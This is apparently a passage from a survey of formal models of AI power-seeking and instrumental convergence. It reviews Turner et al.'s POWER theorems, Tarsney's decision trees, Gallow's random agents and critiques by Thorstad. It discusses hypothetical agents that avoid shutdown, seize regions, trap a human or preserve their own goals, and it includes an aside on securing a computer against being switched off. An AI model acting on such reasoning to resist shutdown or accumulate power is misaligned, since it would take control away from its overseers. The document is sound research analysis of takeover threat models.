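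- **Priority for worse-off regions.** A designer can give extra weight to gains for badly off regions and still add up a separate value for each region. The theorems then apply as before.

A moral constraint would work better. If the designer removes "seize" from the allowed actions, the agent trades five times and stops. But the designer has to identify every action that amounts to seizure, which is difficult.

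Thorstad also suggests that the agent could estimate the probability $\gamma$ that humans would judge an act not to be morally catastrophic, and multiply the act's utility by $\gamma$. If trade alone has $\gamma = 1$, the agent in the example seizes the region only if $9\gamma > 7$, which requires a $\gamma$ above about 0.78 for seizure. But if seizure returned 8,000 tokens instead of eight, the agent would seize the region even with a $\gamma$ of one in a thousand. Thorstad's other version, in which the agent ignores any act whose $\gamma$ falls below a threshold, avoids this weakness but does rely on the agent's estimates being accurate.

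Benson-Tilsen and Soares recommend either building agents that don't maximise or giving agents goals that lead them to treat the human region well. But they warn that such designs can fail in unexpected ways. For example, an agent that accepts any plan above a certain level of utility might reach that level by building a powerful maximiser.

Thorstad's objections apply to the original model, but his restatement makes the people look somewhat safer. Because his agent adds up utility over all time steps, it loses utility while it saves tokens for a seizure. Suppose lamps stay lit and each is worth one unit per step. An agent that only trades can spend every token as soon as it arrives, and has two lamps at step 1 and seven by step 6. An agent that saves for the most profitable seizure has one lamp until step 6 and nine from step 7. It is 21 units behind at step 6 and catches up by two units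 per step, so it is ahead only from step 17. If the world ends anywhere from step 6 to step 16, the original agent, which values only the final state, seizes the region, while Thorstad's agent doesn't.

Thorstad's version of the Bit Universe has a similar effect. He treats a 0 as a spent bit, so a region full of 0s contains nothing worth taking.

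## Markov decision processes: counting reachable futures instead of resources

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed a design for an agent that would only gather resources. Its utility function is either $v$ or $-v$, with equal probability, and it will find out which tomorrow. Suppose $v$ is 1 if the lamp in the locked room ends up lit and $-1$ if it ends up dark. The agent has no reason to light the lamp today, because the gain under one utility function would equal the loss under the other. But it has a reason to get the key, because it can then wait until it learns which utility function it has and set the lamp to match, for a utility of 1. Without the key, the lamp stays dark and the agent's expected utility is 0.

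This agent would ignore the key to any room without the lamp. To get a more general resource gatherer, Armstrong suggested making the agent uncertain among many utility functions, each as probable as its opposite. The resources it gathers then depend on which functions the designer includes and how probable each one is.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, also average over possible goals, but in their model the agent knows its goal and the observer doesn't. They measure the agent's power by how well it could do from its present state, on average across those goals.

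### States, policies and visits

A *Markov decision process* has finite sets of states and actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A reward function $R$ assigns a number to each state, and the agent collects that reward at every step it spends there. A reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\delta^t$, where the discount factor $\delta$ is between 0 and 1, as in the example of endless trade. (Turner and colleagues write $\gamma$ for the discount factor.) A *policy* is a strategy that assigns one action to each state.

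Suppose an agent is in a corridor with two one-way exits. The west exit leads to a lobby with one room, and the east exit leads to a lobby with two rooms. Once the agent enters a room, it stays there permanently.

To compare policies, Turner and colleagues record how often the agent visits each state. The *visit distribution* of a policy $\pi$ from state $s$ is

$$\mathbf f^{\pi,s} = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \delta^t\, \mathbb E[\mathbf e_{s_t}],$$

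where $\mathbf e_{s_t}$ is a list with a 1 for the state the agent is in at step $t$ and a 0 for every other state. If $\delta = 0.9$, an agent that starts in the east lobby and enters the first room has one visit to the lobby and $0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 9$ discounted visits to the room. Multiplying each entry by that state's reward and adding up the results gives the value of the policy.

The set $F(s)$ contains the visit distributions of all policies from $s$. It plays the part of the feasible set, and the value of the best policy is

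$$V_R^*(s,\delta) = \max_{\mathbf f \in F(s)} \mathbf f \cdot R.$$

$F(s)$ has one member when $s$ is the west lobby and two when $s$ is the east lobby. Policies that visit the same states equally often count only once, so a second door into the same room wouldn't add a member.

### Power as an average over goals

Turner and colleagues define the POWER of a state as

$$\text{POWER}(s,\delta) = \frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\;\mathbb E_R\big[V_R^*(s,\delta) - R(s)\big],$$

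where the average runs over a probability distribution of reward functions. They subtract $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor in front turns a discounted total into an average reward per step.

Suppose the reward of each state is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent in the west lobby can only go into the one room and collect its reward $r$ at every later step. Then $V_R^* - R(s) = \delta r/(1-\delta)$, so its POWER is the average of $r$, which is $1/2$. In the east lobby, the agent picks the better of two rooms. The chance that both rewards are below $x$ is $x^2$, so the average of the higher one is

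$$\int_0^1 (1 - x^2)\,dx = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

If the agent also has a key to a third room off the east lobby, its POWER there rises to $3/4$. With $n$ rooms, its POWER is $n/(n+1)$, so each further room adds less than the one before. The second adds $1/6$, the third $1/12$, and the hundredth less than $1/10{,}000$. An agent can therefore have close to the maximum POWER without controlling most of the building.

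The definition takes the average only after the agent has learned its reward function and chosen the best room. If the agent had to choose a room before learning its goal, as Armstrong's agent would if it acted today, it would expect only $1/2$ even in the east lobby. It gains the extra $1/6$ by keeping both rooms open until it knows which it prefers. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner's doctoral dissertation (2022), also studies a game in which a human tells an AI its objective only after the AI has begun to act.

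Large changes in POWER come mostly from moves that the agent can't reverse. If the agent can move between two states in either direction in a single step, and rewards are between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most $1-\delta$, which is 0.01 for $\delta = 0.99$. So an agent that can take a key from its hook and put it back whenever it likes gains almost no POWER by taking the key now.

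An older measure, information-theoretic empowerment, counts futures more directly. In a deterministic world, it is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach in $n$ steps. The modeller has to choose $n$, and Turner and colleagues give an example in which empowerment keeps changing depending on whether $n$ is odd or even. POWER uses the agent's discount factor instead of $n$.

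### More options, for most reward functions

The main theorems compare two states by asking whether one offers everything the other does under different names. $F(s)$ *contains a copy* of $F(s')$ if we can swap some states in pairs so that every visit distribution in $F(s')$ becomes one in $F(s)$. In the example, swapping the two lobbies, and swapping the west room with the first east room, turns the only future available from the west lobby into one available from the east lobby. (The models based on decision trees compare sets of lotteries, which are probability distributions over final outcomes, by inclusion.)

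If $F(s)$ contains a copy of $F(s')$, then $s$ has at least as much POWER as $s'$ for most reward functions, whatever the discount factor. The copy can omit visit distributions that are not uniquely optimal for any reward function. For example, if a corridor joined the two east rooms, moving back and forth between them would never beat staying in the better one.

The theorem about actions needs an extra condition. Suppose the futures that begin with action $a$ contain a copy of those that begin with action $a'$, and the agent can reach the states behind each action only by taking that action now. Then $a$ is optimal for at least as many reward functions as $a'$. Both conditions hold for the two exits, so going east tends to be optimal.

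The strength of the tendency depends on the discount factor. When $\delta$ is close to 0, the agent considers only which lobby has the higher reward, and with independent uniform rewards each exit is best for half of reward functions. When $\delta$ is close to 1, only the rooms matter. Each of the three rooms is equally likely to be the best, so going east is best for two thirds of reward functions.

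If the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited time, its route to its destination doesn't matter, so Turner and colleagues can drop the requirement that the routes match and compare only the sets of states or loops in which the agent could settle. Such an agent tends not to settle in any one state if it could settle in others. In many models, shutdown is a single state with no way out. If the corridor has an off switch and the agent has independent random rewards, shutdown is the best of four possible destinations only a quarter of the time. In Pac-Man, moving into a ghost leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible destinations. Most reward functions over the game's states therefore favour staying alive, though few of them resemble the game's actual score.

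### What "most" counts

Turner and colleagues don't assume that rewards are independent or uniform. They take any reward function and consider all the ways of rearranging its rewards among the states. Suppose the three rooms have rewards 10, 4 and 1, and the agent maximises its long-run average:

| West room | First east room | Second east room | Better exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1 | west |
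| 10 | 1 | 4 | west |
| 4 | 10 | 1 | east |
| 1 | 10 | 4 | east |
| 4 | 1 | 10 | east |
| 1 | 4 | 10 | east |

East wins four times out of six. The proof that it can't lose such a count is short. Take any reward function $R$ that makes the west lobby worth more than the east lobby, and let $R^\phi$ be the same function after the swap that produced the copy. Then

$$V^*_{R^\phi}(\text{west}) \;\le\; V^*_{R}(\text{east}) \;<\; V^*_{R}(\text{west}) \;\le\; V^*_{R^\phi}(\text{east}).$$

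The outer inequalities hold because the east lobby offers a copy of everything the west lobby does. Swapping the rewards of the west options with those of their east copies turns every reward function that favours west into a partner that favours east. Swapping twice gives back the original function, so no two functions share a partner. For example, the first and third rows of the table are partners. Some functions that favour east, such as the one in the last row, are not partners of any function that favours west.

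"Most" is therefore a little misleading. The theorem guarantees only that at least as many rearrangements favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one, and two identical lobbies would satisfy that with a tie. If the larger set includes a future that is the unique best for some reward function and isn't part of the copy, the count is not tied for at least one reward function. The definition also weights every rearrangement equally, though Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that designers may be more likely to specify some than others.

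An action that leads to more POWER isn't always optimal. In one example, going north leads to a state with POWER $3/4$ and going northeast leads to one with POWER $2/3$, but going northeast is optimal for two thirds of reward functions. The northern state gives access to both destinations available from the northeastern state and to one more, but going north is a detour unless the agent wants that extra destination.

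The definition also assumes that the agent can find the best policy. Some policy would pick the winning lottery ticket, but we don't normally say that a person with a stack of tickets has the power to win. Turner and colleagues describe a state with three possible destinations. The agent can reach two of them only by picking exactly the right action out of $10^{10^{10}}$. A neighbouring state has two destinations, both easy to reach. With uniform rewards, the first state's POWER is $3/4$ and the second's is $2/3$. An agent that learns by trial and error will probably never find the two rare actions, so it can expect only $1/2$ from the first state and would do better in the second. Turner and colleagues define a version of POWER for such agents, based on the policies the agents know how to find.

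The results so far don't involve other agents. Turner and colleagues conjecture that when $\delta$ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of any other agents in the environment. They present this as an extrapolation and say they don't yet understand formally when seeking POWER would disempower others. Stavrianos, who studied the multi-agent case with Turner as his mentor, likewise describes the claim that advanced agents will fight over resources as an intuition, and says it wasn't clear at first whether it could be formalised. Turner goes further in his dissertation and predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. That prediction requires a model in which the agent can take over the world and doing so leads to more places to settle than leaving people in charge.

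### The Regional Allocation Model as a decision process

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model can be rewritten in these terms by making the resource pool part of the state. A state of the process is then a pair $(\bar s, R)$, where $R$ now stands for the pool again, plus a count of the steps taken so far. An action consists of an allocation and a choice of what to do in each region, and it leads to

$$(\bar s, R) \;\longmapsto\; \big(T(\bar a, \bar s),\; T^R(R, \bar a, \bar s)\big).$$

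In Turner and colleagues' processes, every action is available in every state, so an action that the pool doesn't allow must work like HALT. The state stays fixed after the last step, so the long-run average reward that the agent maximises depends only on that final state, as in the original model. The number of states grows quickly, since twenty tokens alone give more than a million possible pools.

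The rewritten model is more flexible because any part of the next state can depend on any part of the current one. For example, stored food can rot and people can react to an unused cannon, so a larger pool of resources can make an agent worse off.

If storage is free and the other rules of the original model still hold, Turner and colleagues' first theorem implies a version of the guarantee that extra resources can't reduce POWER. Suppose one agent starts with the pool $R$, and a richer agent also has a surplus $D$ of tokens that no region can produce. Swapping each state $(\bar s, P)$ with $(\bar s, P \cup D)$, for every pool $P$ that contains none of the surplus, turns any policy of the poorer agent into one that the richer agent can follow by leaving its surplus idle. The futures available from the richer agent's starting state therefore include a copy of the poorer agent's futures, so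 the richer agent has at least as much POWER for most reward functions.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's version holds for *every* utility function. The difference arises because their utility functions depend only on the regions, while a reward function on the whole state can also depend on the pool. Some of those reward functions give more reward for ending up without the surplus, so having it may leave the agent worse off.

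Suppose a mine can supply one token of fuel. The agent has one chance to dig, at step 0, and can use the fuel at step 1 to light a lamp. Digging leaves the mine as it was, and the agent can't throw the fuel away. It can finish in one of three states:

| At step 0 | At step 1 | Lamp | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| leave the mine alone | nothing | dark | empty |
| dig | nothing | dark | fuel |
| dig | light the lamp | lit | empty |

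If utility depends only on the lamp, and the agent is equally likely to prefer it lit or dark, the agent needs to dig half the time, and digging does no harm otherwise. If each of the three final states has its own reward, the agent needs to dig under two thirds of reward functions and must not dig under the rest.

The gap can be much wider if the fuel is replaced with ten different souvenirs that no action needs and the agent can throw away any it doesn't want. An agent that leaves the mine alone ends with an empty pool, while one that digs can end with any of 1,024 pools, including the empty one. If utility depends only on the regions, no agent has any reason to dig. If rewards can depend on the pool, digging is necessary for 1,023 out of every 1,024 reward functions. If they can depend only on the number of souvenirs in the pool, digging is necessary for ten out of every eleven.

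The first of those counts would show only that we had included many collectors. Starting from a reward function that ignores the pool doesn't avoid this, because Turner and colleagues' definition of "most" involves rearranging rewards among all the states. That can turn a function that rewards only the lamp into one that rewards an empty pool. To count agents of the kind Benson-Tilsen and Soares had in mind, we would have to rearrange only the utilities of the regions' states and leave the pool out. The resulting statistic would show how often resources are useful as a means.

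### Two agents in a maze

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, extended POWER to two agents and computed it on small grids. One agent, H, stands for a human and the other, A, for a powerful AI. They first trained H on many reward functions while A moved at random. They then froze H's policies and trained A against each one, assuming that an AI learns so much faster than people that their behavior is effectively fixed by comparison. H's POWER is how well its frozen policies do, on average, once A has learned to exploit them, and A's POWER is how well A does.

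The maze has 31 open cells, so there are $31 \times 31 = 961$ joint positions if both agents can occupy the same cell. Each agent gets an independent uniform reward for every joint position, so knowing one agent's rewards reveals nothing about the other's. Harris and simonsdsuo calculate the correlation between the two agents' POWER across all positions. A negative correlation means that positions where one agent has more POWER tend to be positions where the other has less. In a second version, the agents can't share a cell, which leaves 930 joint positions.

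| Discount factor | Agents may share a cell | Agents may not share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, a pattern the paper calls "instrumental misalignment-by-default". But preventing the agents from sharing a cell has opposite effects on short-sighted and far-sighted agents.

Short-sighted agents get in each other's way when they are adjacent. In one position, A stands in a corridor beside H, and in another it stands further off at a junction, where it has more options. When the agents can share a cell, H has more POWER in the first position (0.680 against 0.653). When they can't, A blocks one of H's moves in the first position, and H has less POWER there than in the second (0.640 against 0.651). A also has less POWER when H is close, so both agents benefit from keeping apart, and their interests conflict less than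 when they can share a cell.

When the agents are far-sighted, A can also use the rule to trap H in a dead-end corridor by standing at the entrance. A has its highest POWER in positions where it could soon do this, and H has much less POWER there than elsewhere. As the discount factor increased, signs of this option appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above 0.9.

The trapped human illustrates how one agent can gain options by taking away another's. The negative correlations in the version without blocking are harder to interpret. Because rewards attach to joint positions, H's reward depends as much on A's position as on its own, and each step A takes changes H's reward for every cell in the maze. If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell and the agents could share cells, neither would affect the other, and the correlation across the 961 positions would be exactly zero. So −0.54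 and −0.32 reflect a conflict built into the goals by making each agent's reward depend on the other's position, and the result depends on what rewards can attach to, as it did with the souvenirs.

H also never adapts to A, whereas the inhabitants in the earlier trading example could refuse to trade. Harris and simonsdsuo say their conclusions rest on anecdotal examples and that more realistic rewards would be sparser than uniform random numbers. Gladstone AI, which Harris co-founded, has released the software as an open-source toolchain called POWERplay, so others can test how much the results depend on these choices.

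### Dreamland and permuted goals

Thorstad argues in his 2026 paper that Turner and colleagues' theorems don't show that AI systems would pursue enough power to disempower humanity. The theorems are mainly about avoiding shutdown, which matters most once an AI already wants something dangerous. More POWER also helps an agent that wants to benefit humanity or save the whales. This seems right, and one of Turner and colleagues' own examples supports it. They suggest that optimal policies tend to avoid immediately breaking a vase in a room, since a broken vase leaves fewer options, but avoiding this is not a grab for power. An argument that AI systems would disempower humanity has to defend the conjecture about resources separately.

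Thorstad then proposes to eliminate the shutdown problem by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent can go from any state to any other but can never leave. Each state stands for some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and by the same theorem most reward functions favour entering it.

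Suppose we add a third exit to the corridor example that leads to a Dreamland of 97 states, and the agent can stay in any of them. The agent now has 100 places to settle, and if it is far-sighted and has independent random rewards, it goes to Dreamland 97 percent of the time.

Thorstad sees two possible responses, both bad for the argument. If agents really would go to Dreamland, designers have an easy fix. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that Dreamland's states are much alike and value them similarly, then we can't predict much about its behavior from the number of states, including the fact that shutdown is only one state.

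A practical reply to the first part of the dilemma is that Dreamland has to run on a computer, which people can switch off. If they might do so, Dreamland has an exit that leads to shutdown and that the agent doesn't control. The agent might then have reason to secure the computer before entering, which is the behaviour the designers wanted to prevent. A model that assumes nobody can interfere with Dreamland leaves this problem out.

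The second part is harder to answer. A defender of the theorems could say that training rewarded some outcomes in the outside world and not others, so the agent's goals are likely to distinguish between those outcomes and unlikely to distinguish between one counted sheep and the next. That is plausible, but the argument then depends on how training shapes goals rather than on the number of states in the model.

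Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent maximises the reward function it has, so its behaviour doesn't depend on what most rearrangements of that function would favour. Suppose you value helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. There are 24 ways to rearrange these four values, and in 18 of them a crime has the highest value. Adding more crimes to the list would raise that proportion, but it wouldn't make you any more likely to become a criminal. Thorstad thinks the same is true of a superintelligent agent that has learned, even imperfectly, that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity.

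Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this. They write that we should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking only if we have no other information. They note that we do have other information, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may still be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

I would not put much weight on the count of rearrangements as a probability. But Thorstad's example is persuasive because ordinary upbringing rarely produces people who prefer murder to helping, and the two sides disagree about whether training is that reliable for AI systems. If training determines what an agent wants in familiar situations but leaves its preferences about unfamiliar ones more or less arbitrary, a count over those preferences could be informative. Turner's dissertation extends the theorems to many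 non-optimal decision-makers that can be redirected towards other outcomes by changing their parameters, but he still counts the parameter settings that lead to power-seeking, which doesn't tell us how likely training is to produce them.

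## Decision trees: comparing sets of available lotteries

In a Markov decision process, the agent collects a reward at every step. Tarsney thinks this assumption about an agent's goals is too specific to support a general thesis. In his model, the agent moves through a finite decision tree and cares only about the final outcome, which can be anything.

A decision tree has choice nodes, where the agent picks a branch, and chance nodes, where each branch has a fixed probability. A strategy gives an action for every choice node, and the agent may also choose at random. Each strategy leads to a *lottery*, a probability distribution over final outcomes. The set $\mathcal L(t)$ contains every lottery available from the start of the tree $t$. (Here $t$ stands for a tree and not a time step.)

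Suppose a faulty lamp will settle on red, green or blue, each with probability 1/3. Without a battery, the agent can't influence the colour, so the only available lottery is $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13)$. With one, the agent can raise the probability of any one colour to 1/2, leaving 1/4 for each of the others. It can also choose among these three settings at random, so $\mathcal L(t)$ now contains every mixture of them. If we draw each lottery as a point, the mixtures fill a triangle centred on the lottery available without the battery.

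At a choice node, the agent takes the branch whose tree has the highest value of

$$u(t) = \max_{l \in \mathcal L(t)} \sum_{o} l(o)\,u(o),$$

where $l(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ under lottery $l$.

### Random agents and three kinds of convergence

Tarsney represents ignorance about an agent's goals with a probability distribution over utility functions. It must meet three conditions:

- It doesn't favour any outcome, so exchanging the utilities of two outcomes never changes the probability. (Turner and colleagues' rearrangements of rewards do the same job.)
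- It doesn't rule out any range of utility functions in advance.
- It gives probability zero to utility functions that value every outcome equally, since such an agent has no goals.

A *random agent* has a utility function drawn from such a distribution, maximises expected utility, and breaks ties at random. Tarsney doesn't assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent.

A ranking of decision trees can then be a convergent goal in three senses. Offered a choice between two trees, one ranked above the other, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher one (*weak* convergence), more likely to choose it (*strict*), or certain to choose it, meaning with probability 1 (*absolute*). The claim has to hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions. Tarsney tests four rankings, each of which is a way of saying that $t_i$ gives an agent more power than $t_j$:

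| Ranking | Condition | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | $\mathcal L(t_i)$ contains all of $\mathcal L(t_j)$ and something more | strict |
| Interiority | $\mathcal L(t_j)$ lies inside $\mathcal L(t_i)$ without touching its boundary | absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | inclusion holds after some outcomes in $\mathcal L(t_j)$ trade places | weak |
| Permuted interiority | interiority holds after some outcomes in $\mathcal L(t_j)$ trade places | strict |

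### Inclusion and interiority

Suppose the agent can have a red filter instead of the battery. The filter lets it raise the probability of red to 1/2, but not the probability of green or blue. The agent can leave the filter off, so the filter adds lotteries and removes none.

As with the key in the corridor, an agent can't do worse with the larger set. To prove that inclusion is strictly convergent, Tarsney has to show that some agents do better. Take any lottery in the larger set but not in the smaller one. Because agents can randomise, the smaller set is convex, so a flat surface can separate it from the new lottery. The tilt of that surface gives a utility function that ranks the new lottery above everything in the smaller set. This ranking holds even if the utilities change slightly, so agents with such utilities have a positive probability. They choose the larger set, and all others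 either do the same or toss a coin.

The filter helps an agent that values red more than the average of green and blue. If the three utilities are independent and uniform, half of agents meet that condition and the other half are indifferent, so a random agent takes the filter 75 percent of the time. If nearly every agent wants just one colour, the figure is close to two thirds. Tarsney makes no general claim about the size of the effect, since it depends on how the utilities are distributed.

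With the battery, the old set of available lotteries lies in the interior of the new one. The proof takes the agent's best lottery without the battery and moves a little probability from an outcome the agent likes less to one it likes more. Interiority ensures that this improved lottery is in the new set. In the example, the battery raises the agent's expected utility by $(M-m)/4$, where $M$ is its utility for its favourite colour and $m$ is its average utility over the three colours. This is positive unless the agent is indifferent among all three.

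$\mathcal L(t_i)$ contains all of $\mathcal L(t_j)$ exactly when no agent would lose by choosing $t_i$ over $t_j$. If $\mathcal L(t_i)$ lacked some lottery in $\mathcal L(t_j)$, the separating surface would give a utility function under which an agent does better in $t_j$. Interiority holds exactly when every agent with a goal would gain by choosing $t_i$.

### Letting outcomes trade places

Inclusion can't compare a filter for red with a tool that controls green and blue, although the second seems to give more control. Tarsney therefore relaxes the condition to permuted inclusion, under which it no longer matters *which* outcomes an agent can influence. Permuted inclusion is weakly convergent for the same reason that Turner and colleagues' theorem holds. A random agent is as likely to prefer a set of lotteries to its rearranged copy as the reverse, and adding lotteries to the copy can't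 make it less attractive.

But adding lotteries may not make the copy more attractive to anyone whose choice it would change. In Tarsney's counterexample, the agent can go up or down, and the probabilities of the three outcomes are as follows:

| Choice | First outcome | Second outcome | Third outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| down, first option | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| down, second option | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

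Swapping the first two outcomes turns the upper lottery into the first lower one, so going down gives more power by permuted inclusion. The third outcome has the same probability in every lottery, so it doesn't affect the choice. The expected utility of going up exceeds that of the first lower lottery by $(u_1 - u_2)/6$ and that of the second by $(u_1 - u_2)/3$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the utilities of the first two outcomes. An agent that prefers the first outcome goes up, and one that prefers the second goes down. Each preference is equally likely, and the extra lottery helps only agents that would have gone down anyway, so it doesn't raise the probability of going down above one half.

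The counterexample works only in trees with chance nodes. Without them, each strategy that doesn't randomise leads to one certain outcome, and permuted inclusion just means that more outcomes are reachable. The additional outcome is then the best one for some agents that would otherwise have chosen the smaller set, so the convergence is strict.

Permuted interiority restores strict convergence when there is chance. Under this condition, the larger set $A$ surrounds $B'$, a rearranged copy of the smaller set $B$. Agents that prefer $B'$ to $B$ also prefer $A$ to $B$, and they are as common as agents that prefer $B$ to $B'$. To break the tie, Tarsney looks for agents that prefer $B$ to $B'$ but still choose $A$. He gradually changes a utility function that favours $B$ into one that favours $B'$. At some point, $B$ and $B'$ are equally good, and $A$ is better than both because it surrounds $B'$.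 A utility function from just before that point gives an agent that slightly prefers $B$ to $B'$ but likes $A$ best.

An agent won't always choose the branch that gives it more power. In Tarsney's example, one branch offers a choice between two certain outcomes, and the other leads to a coin toss between two others. This doesn't fit his definition, because mixtures of two outcomes form a line, which has no interior in the space of lotteries over four outcomes. For an example that fits, suppose one branch makes the lamp blue with probability 0.8, and red or green with probability 0.1 each. The other makes it red with probability about 0.8 and lets the agent adjust all three probabilities slightly. The second branch gives more power by permuted interiority, but an agent that wants only blue takes the first.

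### Resources, survival and information

In the Regional Allocation Model, the outcomes are the final states of the regions. With free storage, an agent with a larger pool can reach every final state it could reach with a smaller one, so the larger pool gives inclusion if it also makes any new final state reachable. This result holds only if the agent's goals ignore the pool itself. Otherwise, some agents would do better without the surplus, as with the fuel from the mine.

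A larger pool never gives interiority in that model because outcomes are deterministic. An agent that can already reach its favourite final state can get it for certain, so it gains nothing from a larger pool. Interiority requires a resource that improves the prospects of every possible goal. Tarsney suggests money, energy and computing power, but admits that treating them as useful for *any* end involves "quite a bit of idealization".

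He argues that survival usually gives at least inclusion. An agent that no longer exists has only one lottery left, and if it survived it could get the same lottery by doing nothing. This is an idealisation too, since people may react differently to an idle machine and a dismantled one. Free information also gives at least weak inclusion, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. For example, suppose a coin is under a cup and the lamp lights only when the agent guesses correctly. Without looking, the agent can light the lamp with probability 1/2. If it may look first, it can choose any probability from 0 to 1.

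Acquiring a resource usually has a drawback. Suppose that fetching the battery makes the lamp jam on blue with probability $p$. For $p$ below 1/9, the old lottery still lies strictly inside the new set, so every random agent fetches the battery, including one that hates blue. Above 1/9, neither set contains the other. With $p = 0.2$, an agent that wants only red fetches the battery, because this raises its chance of success from 0.33 to 0.4. An agent that wants anything but blue does not fetch it, because its chance would fall from 0.67 to 0.6. Permuting the colours doesn't make the sets comparable, since the old lottery gives each colour the same probability. None of Tarsney's four rankings applies in this case.

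### Why no ranking covers every choice

One might hope for a better definition of power that ranks every pair of trees. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking is even weakly convergent. With three colours, his construction gives the agent a choice between two devices. The first rules out any one colour and makes the other two equally likely. The second raises any one colour to 3/5 and leaves 1/5 for each of the others. Their value depends on how many colours the agent likes:

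| Device | Utility 1 for one colour, 0 for two | Utility 1 for two colours, 0 for one |
|---|---|---|
| rule out a colour | 1/2 | 1 |
| favour a colour | 3/5 | 4/5 |

Nearly all agents choose the second device if nearly all are hard to please, as in the first column of values, and the first device if nearly all are easy to please. Both populations can satisfy Tarsney's conditions, so neither device can rank above the other, nor can they rank equally.

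Tarsney considers measuring power by the agent's greatest chance of bringing about an event, averaged over all events. If we leave out the impossible and certain events, the first device scores 0.75, since it can give any single colour a probability of 1/2 and any pair a probability of 1. The second scores 0.7. The measure ranks the first device higher, but a population of agents that each want one colour would choose the second. A usable measure must include some information about what the agents want.

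The problem matters less when an agent has a chance of *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No decision tree is worth more to any agent than one that gives it absolute power. Expected utilities change smoothly with the available probabilities, so near-absolute power is almost as valuable. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining such power, unless they already have excellent prospects or would have to give up a lot to attempt it.

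That exception can be large. Suppose the lamp has a hundred equally likely colours, and the agent can gamble for complete control of it, getting its least favourite colour if it fails. An agent that wants only one colour gambles if its chance of success is above 1 percent, while an agent that dislikes only one colour needs a chance above 99 percent. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a related point about the degree of power-seeking by comparing AI systems to states. A state that seeks power may not obliterate its rivals, since it may also care somewhat about the people who live in them.

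Tarsney thinks convergence may predict little in a world with many powerful agents, where nobody can hope for absolute power and seeking power means giving up, say, a quiet private life. Having power in his sense also doesn't always take it from others. In his example, friends ordering pizza would each defer to anyone who suggested a topping, so each of them has absolute power over the order. Agents that want different things and won't defer can't all have absolute power, but Tarsney leaves open when seeking power would mean disempowering others.

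### Gallow's random desires

Tarsney mostly sets aside agents that care about their own actions, though he notes that a strong enough aversion to seeking power would defeat any claim of absolute convergence. Gallow allows such preferences. The desires of his superintelligent agent, Sia, assign a number to each way the world could be. In what he calls a *grand world* decision, a description of the world includes what Sia chose, so two different acts never lead to the same world. He defends this by arguing that an agent that loves calculating the digits of $\pi$ might not want to stop to repurpose humanity's atoms.

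Gallow samples Sia's desires so that every world has the same average value, values above and below that average are equally likely, and the values of different worlds are independent. Sia is then as likely to prefer the first as the second of any two acts with different expected consequences, however useful one of them might look. The same holds for complete plans.

Under the grand world assumption, permuted inclusion is the only one of Tarsney's rankings that can still hold. Taking the battery and leaving it never lead to the same world, so no lottery is available after both choices, which rules out inclusion and interiority. Permuted interiority also fails, because some worlds have probability zero after either choice.

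An agent that cares only about the colour of the lamp is certain to take the free battery. If its values for six worlds, one for each colour with the battery and one for each colour without, are instead drawn independently from a normal distribution, the probability that it takes the battery is only about 60 percent, because many such agents care strongly about whether they used a battery. Gallow is right that real agents can have such preferences. But if every means matters to an agent as much as the end it serves, we should expect instrumental reasons to affect its choices only weakly. A more useful test would let preferences about means vary in strength.

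Gallow does find three biases. First, Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. If her desires follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard deviation of her expected utility for an act $A$ is

$$\sigma \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_W P_A(W)^2},$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability of world $W$ if she chooses $A$. Suppose one act leads to a single world, another to either of two equally likely worlds, and a third to any of four. Averaging over more worlds pulls an act's expected utility towards the middle, where it is less often the best. The three acts come out best about 38, 33 and 29 percent of the time, although any two of them are evenly matched. Gallow sees no reason why gathering resources would leave less to chance, and thinks that cognitive enhancement may leave more.

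Second, Sia favours choices that allow more choices later. Suppose she is offered a different prize each day, and the game ends when she takes one. With five prizes that are equally likely to be her favourite, she takes the first only one time in five. She is more likely to wait than to take the first prize whether she plans everything at the start or reconsiders each day. This bias can favour risking death over staying alive. If she can repeatedly choose between a safe option that ends the game and another round of Russian roulette, she is more likely to start by playing, because only playing leads to further choices.

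Third, she tends to preserve her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and later choose between prizes $a$ and $b$, or change them so that she will choose $a$. Keeping them leaves two possible worlds open, and changing them leaves one. If each of the three is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires with probability $2/3$. This is a tendency in certain decisions, not a requirement of rationality, so it is compatible with the conclusion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*.

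A commenter on an early draft of Gallow's paper objected that his models leave out actions such as improving technology, which help an agent pursue its goals later. Gallow replied that any two complete plans are still evenly matched. More plans may begin with such an action, which favours it, but their results may be less predictable, which counts against it. He didn't know which effect would be larger.

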